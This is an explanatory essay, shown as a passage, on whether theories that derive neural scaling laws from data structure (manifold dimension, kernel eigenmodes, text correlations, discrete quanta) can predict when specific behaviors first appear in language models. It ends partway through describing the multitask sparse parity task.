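# Can theories that derive neural scaling laws from data structure predict when particular behaviors appear?

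## What scaling laws predict and what a forecast of onset would need

Neural scaling laws are empirical regularities that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps to fit a set of examples better. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its error is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss at a single position is zero if that probability was 1 and about 6.9 if it was 1 in 1,000.

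Theories of neural scaling laws try to explain why loss falls along a power law and what sets the exponent. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that power laws already present in the data are the cause. The scaling laws themselves don't predict when a model will first do some particular thing, such as add three-digit numbers, but a theory that can derive the overall loss curve from the data might.

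### The power law for loss

A common form of the law, for a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of data, is

$$L(N) = L_\infty + C N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of scale removes, since text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant $C$ sets its height and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured $\alpha$ at about 0.076, on models that ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Ten times the parameters then multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. Halving it would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters. (Their own fit has no floor term, so in it the 16% applies to the whole loss. An exponent from a fit without a floor doesn't carry over exactly to a formula that has one,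 so the figure is a guide to the size of the effect.)

Such curves extrapolate well within a fixed recipe. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter language model trained with eight times the largest compute in the fit had a loss on or slightly below the predicted curve. But the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model.

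Suppose a behavior matters on one token in a million, and a model's loss on those tokens is 7 without the behavior and near zero with it. Acquiring the behavior then lowers the average loss by about 0.000007. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a network's shape while keeping the number of parameters fixed moves the loss by up to a few percent, which is many thousands of times larger than this effect. So the average loss can fall as predicted whether or not the model has acquired the behavior. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden improvements, each on its own small set of tokens.

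Loss carries some information about what models can do. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have matching capabilities, even when their architectures differ. But this match doesn't follow from the power law, so researchers have to measure it on existing models. It can also fail. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical training loss performed substantially differently on tasks.

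### Onset, and four questions about it

Behaviors that seem to appear suddenly are usually called emergent abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes the definition Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, which says an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' improvement. In one standard example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

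Krakauer and colleagues reasonably ask what "cannot be predicted" means here, since the definition conflates a fact about scores with a claim about what forecasters can do. It is clearer to start from onset, the first point, in training or in model size, at which a named behavior passes a stated threshold on a stated measure. On the addition scores, a threshold of 5% puts the onset at the 13-billion-parameter model. The first model to pass 50% is the 175-billion-parameter one, but the onset for that threshold could be anywhere in the thirteenfold gap between the two, where these figures include no models.

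The measure matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-way multiple-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the wrong answers, the right one comes out on top and the model scores a full point. If the 0.6 sits on a single wrong answer, the model scores zero. A measure based on the probability of the right answer would treat the two cases as identical. (Some researchers hold that many apparent jumps are artifacts of the measure for reasons of this kind.)

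"When will it appear?" also covers several different questions:

- Whether the behavior will appear at all, at any scale that anyone is going to train.
- In what order behaviors will appear. A theory can get this right without being able to put a number on any of them.
- At what scale a behavior will appear, in parameters, tokens or training steps.
- In which training run. Two runs with the same data and the same size can differ only in their seed, the random starting point, and still come out differently.

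The last of these matters because seeds can make a large difference. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They looked at ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, and they defined onset as the first saved copy in which the model's most likely next token was the correct one. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the onset still varied between runs of the same size.

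Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split on a standard multiple-choice exam. They took a model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its last layers using 80 different random seeds, and trained each version further on a mix in which 10% of the data were exam questions. One group of models scored near 0% and couldn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The two groups remained visible when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain them. A model three times as large scored around or above 25% with every seed. Scrambling the last layers is only a stand-in for training from scratch, which would take far too much compute to repeat 80 times. But the pattern was similar in small networks trained from scratch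 with hundreds of seeds. In those networks, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, even where the typical run's performance jumped.

If this holds generally, the best available forecast near the onset is a probability of success at each scale, rather than a single scale at which the behavior appears.

### Curve fits and theories

A curve fit takes the scores of models that already exist, chooses a formula and extends it to larger ones. A theory of the kind at issue here computes the answer from the data before training starts. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, for example, a network learns a skill once it has seen some threshold number $\tau$ of examples that use it. If a skill helps on one example in a million and $\tau$ is 1,000, the skill should appear at about a billion training examples, and nobody needs to have seen a model do it first. (The value of $\tau$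 has to come from somewhere, of course. If it comes from watching earlier models learn, then part of the theory is a curve fit too.)

The difference matters most where forecasts would be most useful. When every small model scores zero, there is no slope to extend.

### How well curve fits of task scores have done

Scaling-law fits can be good where models already show some skill. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute. They add that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

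Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to training compute, assuming that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law. They then predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. But they fitted only runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to help. Their results are therefore good evidence about how a skill grows after its onset, but they can't show whether the onset could be predicted from models that don't yet show the skill.

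Other results are much less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. Results also depended heavily on small experimental choices. On one question-answering task, which training corpus looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell with scale in one laboratory's set-up but followed a clean scaling law in another's.

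The 39% figure probably somewhat understates the share of tasks that are predictable. A task counted as predictable only if its scores fitted a straight line after a transformation of the loss, so tasks that followed an S-shaped curve were classed as irregular. A more flexible formula might fit some of them. But an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat lower end, and someone forecasting onset has data only from that part of the curve.

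Part of the difficulty comes from how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probability against the available answers, and fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how much probability a model will give each wrong answer on each question. Changes in these probabilities don't cancel out in the average, because whether a shift between two wrong answers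 changes the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around the problem of zero scores by giving small models help: the opening part of a worked solution, a solution with some words blanked out, or a stronger model that influences the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and adding help had much the same effect as using a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to scale and help together, then use it to predict the accuracy of a large model without help.

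They tested this on Delphi, a series of language models of increasing size whose unaided scores on GSM8K stay at the noise floor until about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. Using only models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, and the version of the method that uses a stronger model, they predicted the $10^{23}$-operation model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ operations barely improved it. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

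This seriously weakens the second half of Wei and colleagues' definition. The small models' unaided scores did not indicate that the skill would appear, but other measurements on the same models did. The method requires a task with a correct answer and either a worked solution or a model that is already better at the task. It is also still a curve fit and does not explain why the skill appears where it does.

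### What counts as a fair test

A forecast of onset, including its measure and threshold, should be fixed before anyone sees the result. Otherwise a forecaster could claim success on three-digit addition with a prediction of either 13 billion parameters or 175 billion. *Predict before you train* (2026) meets this standard for loss in particle physics. It fits a scaling law, then tests it on five further models, trained after the fit with up to 113 times the compute of any model in it. Every loss came within 1% of the prediction. Van Adrichem and colleagues also kept their large models out of the fit, but their test is weaker because those models already existed, and it is hard to rule out that the known results influenced the choice of formula.

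The forecast also needs an error range. "About a billion examples" is a much stronger claim if it means within a factor of two than if it means within a factor of a hundred. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives error ranges for its loss predictions on seven large language-model runs that were not used in the fit. For onset, the range for a single run has to be at least as wide as the spread between seeds, so a test with one run per size can't distinguish a wrong theory from an unlucky seed.

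Finally, the test has to include behaviors that never appear. Otherwise, a theory that predicts every skill will eventually appear would be right about every skill tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison the cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because they considered prediction there trivial. That's reasonable when the goal is to forecast accuracy, but those cases would reveal false alarms in forecasts of onset. So would the small Pythia models that finished training without learning to continue a repeated sequence.

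## Scaling exponents from the dimension of the data

One family of theories derives the exponent $\alpha$ from a single property of the data, its intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and it is usually far smaller than the number of raw input values. A video frame of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the cup's angle and the lamp's brightness change, two numbers identify any frame. The frames then lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the million-dimensional space of possible images. Such a surface, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold.

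Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that when data are plentiful, the exponent for model size is about $4/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data manifold.

### Deriving 4/d

Suppose a model has to approximate a smooth function of $d$ variables, each running from 0 to 1. It does this by cutting the space into small cubes of width $s$ and fitting a simple formula inside each one. There are $s^{-d}$ cubes. If the model can afford roughly one cube per parameter, then $N = s^{-d}$, which gives a width of

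$$s = N^{-1/d}$$

With 10,000 parameters, the cubes are 0.01 wide in two dimensions but 0.32 wide in eight.

The error depends on the width. If the model predicts one constant value throughout a cube, it is wrong by an amount proportional to $s$, since that is how far the function can drift from one side to the other. If it fits a sloping plane instead, only the curvature of the function is left over, and the error is proportional to $s^2$. Squaring this error to get the loss gives

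$$L \propto (s^2)^2 = s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

Sharma and Kaplan need three more steps to apply this to neural networks. First, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. These networks compute functions made of flat sloping pieces, so the second kind of fit applies. Second, language models minimize the negative log probability of the next token rather than a squared error. But when predictions are close to the best possible, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the prediction error, so the exponent is the same. Third, they conjecture that a network finds the data manifold and uses its parameters to divide up that manifold rather than the full space of raw inputs.

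For language, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies $d \approx 4/0.076 \approx 53$. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion) times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16. This would explain why the loss falls so slowly as language models grow. It may also explain why the power law holds over such a long range of model sizes, since even an enormous increase in parameters narrows the regions only slightly.

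Strictly, $4/d$ is a lower bound on the exponent, because the loss can fall faster if the function has a simple structure that the network can use. Sharma and Kaplan give the example of a function that is a sum of two parts, each depending on its own inputs. A network can model the parts separately, so the exponent should depend on the larger of the two dimensions rather than their sum.

The 4 is uncertain because it depends on how smooth the function is. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) makes a weaker smoothness assumption and gets $2/d$ for model size and $2/(2+d)$ for data. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also uses $2/d$, so the same 0.076 implies a dimension of about 26, though the paper treats such values as order-of-magnitude estimates.

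### Measuring the dimension separately

Computing $d$ as $4/\alpha$ would make a test of the theory circular, so Sharma and Kaplan measured $d$ from the activations of trained networks, which are the numbers that a network's internal units produce for each input. They treated each input's activations as a point in space and compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. These distances tend to be closer to equal when the space has more dimensions. The chance that the second is more than twice the first is $2^{-d}$, which is 25% for two dimensions and about 0.1% for ten. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but above that it is less reliable and usually underestimates $d$.

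In the cleanest test, student networks of various sizes learned to imitate a "teacher" network with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, using an unlimited supply of examples. The measured dimension of the students' activations was close to $4/\alpha$ throughout this range. Changing the loss from the squared error to the error raised to another power $p$ changed the exponent to about $2p/d$, as the derivation implies. Other teachers were sums of smaller ones, such as a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. The measured dimension was then roughly the sum of the smaller teachers' dimensions, while $4/\alpha$ matched the larger of the two alone. That result is good evidence for the mechanism, since a mere correlation between dimension and exponent would not have produced it.

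Results for image classifiers were mixed. For small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, $4/\alpha$ matched the measured dimension quite well. But even the smallest of these networks did better on their training images than on new ones, so the exponent reflected limited data as well as limited parameters. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

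For language, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activations of the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at the last token of 10,000 different texts. They measured a dimension of more than 90, while $4/\alpha$ is about 53. This is consistent with the bound, as any dimension above 53 would be. If the bound is used as an estimate, a dimension of 90 gives an exponent of 0.044, and halving the reducible loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters, instead of 9,000 times. The true gap could be larger because the method tends to underestimate high dimensions.

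The measured dimension also depends on which layer and which tokens are used. In GPT-2's first attention layer it was about 50 to 80, which would fit the theory, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as a success because they saw no good reason to think that layer captures what matters for predicting the next token. When they took all 1,024 tokens from a single passage, the dimension was only about 7. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses the middle layers of language models that send each token through only some of their parts. Its theory includes a smoothness parameter, and estimates of that parameter from model scaling and from data scaling don't quite agree. Because one can choose the layer and choose between 2 and 4 in the formula, a rough match for language would not be very strong evidence for the theory.

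### Four regimes

Sharma and Kaplan considered only model size, assuming unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data and distinguished two reasons why more data or a larger model helps.

In a resolution-limited regime, the resource being scaled up is the one that limits performance. The argument above covers parameters. For data, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of examples, so a smooth model can err less between examples. In both cases, the exponent is about $4/d$ under the same assumptions as before.

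In a variance-limited regime, the resource being increased, either data or model size, is already plentiful, and the other is the bottleneck. For example, a small model may have far more training examples than it needs. More data can't make the model more expressive, but its parameters still depend slightly on which examples were in the training set. The loss from this random variation shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data are.

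| What grows | What is held fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | About $4/d$ |
| Parameters | A very large dataset | Resolution-limited | About $4/d$ |
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the network | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |

(In the last row the exponent applies to width, the number of units per layer. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width in a deep network, so the exponent for parameters is about one half.)

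Bahri and colleagues tested the variance-limited predictions by training models of around 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on around 100 examples. The exponents were close to the predicted value of 1 across several datasets, network designs and loss functions. In teacher-student experiments, the resolution-limited exponents closely matched $4/d$ for both data and model size. On standard image datasets, however, the researchers describe the relationship between dimension and exponent as "less clear". The theory therefore predicts exponents best when the exponent is the same for all data or when the experimenter chose the dimension.

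In an experiment more relevant to behaviors, Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, into fewer, broader categories. The number of categories changed how well the networks did but had no visible effect on the data exponent. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the images strongly affected the exponent. The exponent therefore seems to depend mainly on the inputs, and much less on which distinctions the network has to draw. That's convenient for predicting loss curves, but the exponent carries little information about any particular distinction.

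### What follows for a single behavior

In the simplest version of this theory, the regions shrink everywhere at once and every kind of error falls along the same power law. No behavior then has a natural onset, although one can still impose a threshold. If the error on some behavior is $cN^{-\alpha}$ and the behavior counts as present once the error is below $\varepsilon$, the onset is at

$$N = \left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

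The theory supplies $\alpha$ but not $c$, which sets how hard the behavior is. For language, $1/\alpha$ is about 13, so an estimate of $c$ that is 10% too high puts the onset at 3.5 times the correct number of parameters, and an estimate that is double the true value puts it at about 9,000 times. Even if the theory were exactly right about the loss, forecasting onset with it would require knowing $c$ for each behavior to within a few percent.

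Errors may also not all fall at the same rate. In the three-digit addition example, accuracy rose from 1% to 80% while the model grew by a factor of 29. If accuracy is roughly the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, the loss on those answers fell from 4.6 to 0.22, a factor of about 21. That implies an exponent of about 0.9, twelve times the exponent for text as a whole. The calculation is crude, and all-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the gap, but these models still seem to have improved at addition faster than the average rate.

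The theory could perhaps account for this if different parts of the data have different dimensions. An exponent of 0.9 corresponds to a dimension of about 4.4, which isn't absurd for a narrow task. Similarly, in the experiments with summed teachers, the part with more inputs set the exponent for the total, presumably because the error on the smaller part fell faster and became negligible. To make a forecast this way, someone would have to measure the dimension of a task such as addition before any model could do it. Sharma and Kaplan's measurements don't provide that, since they come from the activations of trained networks.

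Theories of discrete skills assume that a model learns each piece of knowledge all at once, the opposite of what smooth approximation theories assume. Percolation models try to combine the two approaches. But the mathematics of smooth approximation can also produce sequential learning.

### Patterns learned in order

Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input by taking a weighted sum of the known values at the training inputs. The weights depend on how similar the training inputs are to the new input and to each other, as measured by a fixed function called the kernel. Extremely wide neural networks with suitable starting parameters behave like kernel regression during training.

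Given a kernel and a distribution of data, one can break any target function into a sum of basic patterns, called eigenmodes. Each has a positive number attached, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which measures how strongly the kernel favors that pattern. Broad, slowly varying patterns typically have large eigenvalues, while finely detailed ones have small eigenvalues. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, showed that the fraction of pattern $i$ that the model has learned is approximately

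$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number that falls as training examples are added. The model has learned almost nothing of a pattern while $\kappa$ is far above $\lambda_i$, half of it when the two are equal, and nearly all of it once $\kappa$ is far below. In the case without regularization (a penalty that favors simpler functions), the fractions add up to exactly the number of training examples, $n$. This condition determines $\kappa$. It also means that the patterns compete, so a kernel that favors one pattern more strongly must learn others more slowly.

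Suppose the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = 1/i^2$. Solving for $\kappa$ shows that the model has learned half of the 10th pattern after about 15 examples and half of the 100th after about 157. This calculation gives both the order and the timing without training a model. But the transitions are gradual. The 100th pattern goes from 10% learned at about 52 examples to 90% at about 470, and many of its neighbors are partly learned over the same range.

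Transitions are sharper when many patterns share an eigenvalue. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, studied inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where the patterns fall into groups according to how finely they vary. The model learns almost nothing of a group until the number of examples approaches the number of patterns in it. In a related experiment with 20-dimensional random inputs, the first two groups had 20 and 210 patterns, and the error dropped sharply at about 20 and 210 examples. Stronger regularization blurred these steps. The theory also matched the errors of finite networks trained on artificial data and on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. For the digits, the researchers computed the eigenvalues from all the images, including the test images, so this was a check of the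 theory more than a forecast.

A model can learn patterns one after another while its total loss follows a smooth scaling law. Bahri and colleagues showed that if the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-(1+a)}$, the total loss falls as $D^{-a}$, and that for smooth kernels on a $d$-dimensional manifold $a$ is typically proportional to $1/d$. The average curve can therefore look just as the resolution argument predicts.

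*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) came closer to forecasting onset from real data. It gives a formula that approximates the eigenvalues for a broad class of kernels, using only the kernel's formula and the variance of the data along each of its main directions. A pattern that involves several directions has an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their variances, so the model learns patterns along high-variance directions first. On image datasets, the formula predicted how many examples kernel regression would need to bring the error on a given pattern below a threshold.

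They then tried ordinary three-layer networks, which unlike kernel methods can develop new internal features during training. They trained each network on a single pattern and measured its onset in the full sense, by counting the training steps until the error fell to 0.1. The number of steps was nearly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ computed from the data. Because each network learned only one pattern, the experiment doesn't show that a network learning many at once would acquire them in the same order. The underlying approximation was also less accurate on simpler datasets such as handwritten digits, whose statistics are further from a bell curve.

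The main obstacle to applying this to language models is that an eigenmode isn't a behavior. An eigenmode is a mathematical pattern defined over all possible inputs, and a behavior such as adding three-digit numbers would presumably be a mixture of a great many of them. The error on that behavior would fall gradually as the model learned each eigenmode, unless most of the mixture's weight were on eigenmodes with similar eigenvalues. Language models also change their internal features as they train, so there is no fixed kernel from which to predict the order in which they learn eigenmodes.

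### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive scaling laws without using manifolds or kernels. Their theory applies when the amount of training data limits performance. It starts from the observation that a model can use distant context only if it has seen enough text to detect that distant words are related.

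They measure two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them. They assume the correlation falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how much uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor sees more context. With $n$ tokens of context, the uncertainty exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.

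In a training set of $P$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ stands out from the noise only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance is about

$$n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining error comes from the context it can't yet use. Putting $n^*$ into the formula for uncertainty gives a reducible loss proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, and so a data exponent of

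$$\alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. The slopes of the loss curves matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range they could test.

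This result is considerably better for language than the dimension theory's, but it isn't quite a prediction from text alone. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained language models, using the largest training set they had. Different kinds of model gave consistent values, which supports treating $\gamma$ as a property of the text. Finding the exponent for a new corpus would still require training at least one good model on it. The tests also reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory's assumption about fast learning within that distance may not hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

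The theory predicts the loss but not when any named behavior will appear. It does, however, predict how much data a model needs before it can use context at a given distance. Rearranging the formula for $n^*$ shows that the amount needed for distance $n$ is proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. For TinyStories, where the measured $\beta$ is 0.88, using context ten times as far back should take about 58 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by plotting the loss for each context length against $P/n^{2\beta}$, and the curves approximately coincided. For one type of model on TinyStories, they lined up better with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7 than with 0.88. At 0.65, ten times the distance would take only 20 times the text. The loss exponent still fitted in that case, so the theory can predict the loss correctly even when its estimate of a threshold is off by a factor of about three.

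A behavior that relies on a word 30 tokens back presumably can't appear much before the model can use context at that distance. But the strongest correlations at that distance determine when the model can start using it, and the relationship that a particular behavior depends on may be far rarer. The behavior could therefore appear much later, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are not enough to predict how much later.

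## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency on an artificial task

If rarity can delay a behavior by an amount that the loss curve doesn't reveal, it makes sense to try a theory in which rarity sets the onset directly. The model of Michaud and colleagues does this with three assumptions:

- What a network must learn in order to predict well divides into separate pieces of skill or knowledge, which they call quanta (singular: quantum). A network has either learned a quantum fully or not at all.
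- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The use frequency of the quanta, meaning the share of training tokens on which each one improves the prediction, follows a power law.

A quantum might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. Scaling up a network then changes only how many quanta it has learned.

### From frequencies to a scaling law

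The closest forerunner is a model of pure memorization that Hutter (2021) analyzed in *Learning Curve Theory*. Each example has one feature, such as a word, which determines the correct label. The learner keeps a table of the features it has seen, so its error is the probability that a new example's feature is not in the table. If the $k$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error after $D$ examples falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Hutter also tested this on the first 20,469 words of a book. The error followed a power law until the rarest words, whose frequencies no longer fit the pattern, began to affect it.

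Michaud and colleagues replaced the single sighting with a threshold of $\tau$ examples and added a limit from the size of the network. They give the $k$-th quantum a use frequency of

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. They assume that each token depends on a single quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of

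$$L(n) = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k > n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

So the reducible loss is just the combined frequency of everything the network hasn't learned yet, multiplied by a constant. For large $n$, an integral approximates the last sum well, and the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. This gives

$$L(n) = L_\infty + C n^{-\alpha}$$

with $L_\infty = a$ and $C = (b-a)/(\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1))$. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that every quantum helps by the same amount. If the loss before learning is instead $-\log p_k$, so that rare quanta help more, the formula picks up a factor of $\log n$ but is still close to a power law.

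The exponents for parameters and data follow from how many quanta each resource allows. If every quantum takes up $c$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $n = N/c$ of them, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, a training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ tokens that use quantum $k$. The last quantum the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$, which means

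$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

Putting this into $n^{-\alpha}$ gives a data exponent of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$.

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size. Given that value, the theory predicts that use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.076}$ and that the data exponent is 0.071, so loss should fall slightly more slowly with data than with parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies of several kinds of network and found them too messy to support or contradict it.

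### The onset formula and its sensitivity

The step that produced the data exponent also gives a forecast for each skill separately. A network should learn a skill with use frequency $p$ once the training data reach

$$D = \frac{\tau}{p}$$

If $\tau$ is 1,000, a skill used on one in a billion tokens should appear after a trillion tokens, and a skill used on one in ten billion should appear after ten trillion. A tenfold error in either the frequency or $\tau$ therefore shifts the forecast tenfold.

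The number of parameters a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's rank. Since $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, both are proportional to $p^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$. A tenfold error in frequency therefore shifts the forecast number of parameters by a factor of $10^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which is 8.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.076. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so someone who scales up both would misjudge the compute by a factor of about 85.

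That's a large error, but far smaller than the factor of 9,000 that a twofold misjudgment caused in the resolution argument. A forecaster who knows the frequency only roughly can still get a useful answer.

The parameter forecast requires more inputs than the data forecast. With $\alpha = 0.076$, a skill used on one token in a billion is about the 20-millionth quantum. At 1,000 parameters per quantum (an invented figure), the network would need 20 billion parameters. But fits that include a floor term often give larger exponents, and with $\alpha = 0.34$ the same skill would be about the 2-millionth quantum. The skill appears only once the network has both enough parameters and enough data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are not independent in real networks, because larger networks learn more from the same data.

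The size of $\tau$ also affects how much onset should vary between runs. In Hutter's model, where one sighting is enough, onset depends on when that sighting happens to occur, and it would vary by a factor of nearly 60 across the middle 90% of runs. With a threshold of 1,000, the randomness in when sightings occur mostly averages out, and the typical variation is about 3%. So if two runs on randomly drawn data learn the same skill at very different times, then according to the theory at that threshold, most of the difference must come from something else, such as the starting parameters.

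A particular behavior may also depend on several quanta. If it needs all of them, it appears only when the model learns the rarest one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that performance on a task will appear to jump if its quanta have similar frequencies, and will improve gradually if their frequencies vary widely. Forecasting such a behavior would require knowing which quanta it uses. Nobody has a list of the quanta of language, although Michaud and colleagues tried to extract one from a small Pythia model. They first tested the theory on an artificial task whose quanta they had defined themselves.

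### Multitask sparse parity

The task is called multitask sparse parity. In the main experiments, each input consists of 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits. The correct answer is the parity of those three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. For example, if control bit 2 is on and subtask 2 uses task bits 5, 17 and 80, the other 97 task bits don't affect the answer. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which three bits matter for each subtask.

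The task bits are random, and control bit $i$ is on with probability proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

Parity suits the theory because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three bits can still only guess the answer, since the third bit flips it half the time. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100, and the network gets very little feedback until it is close to the right ones.

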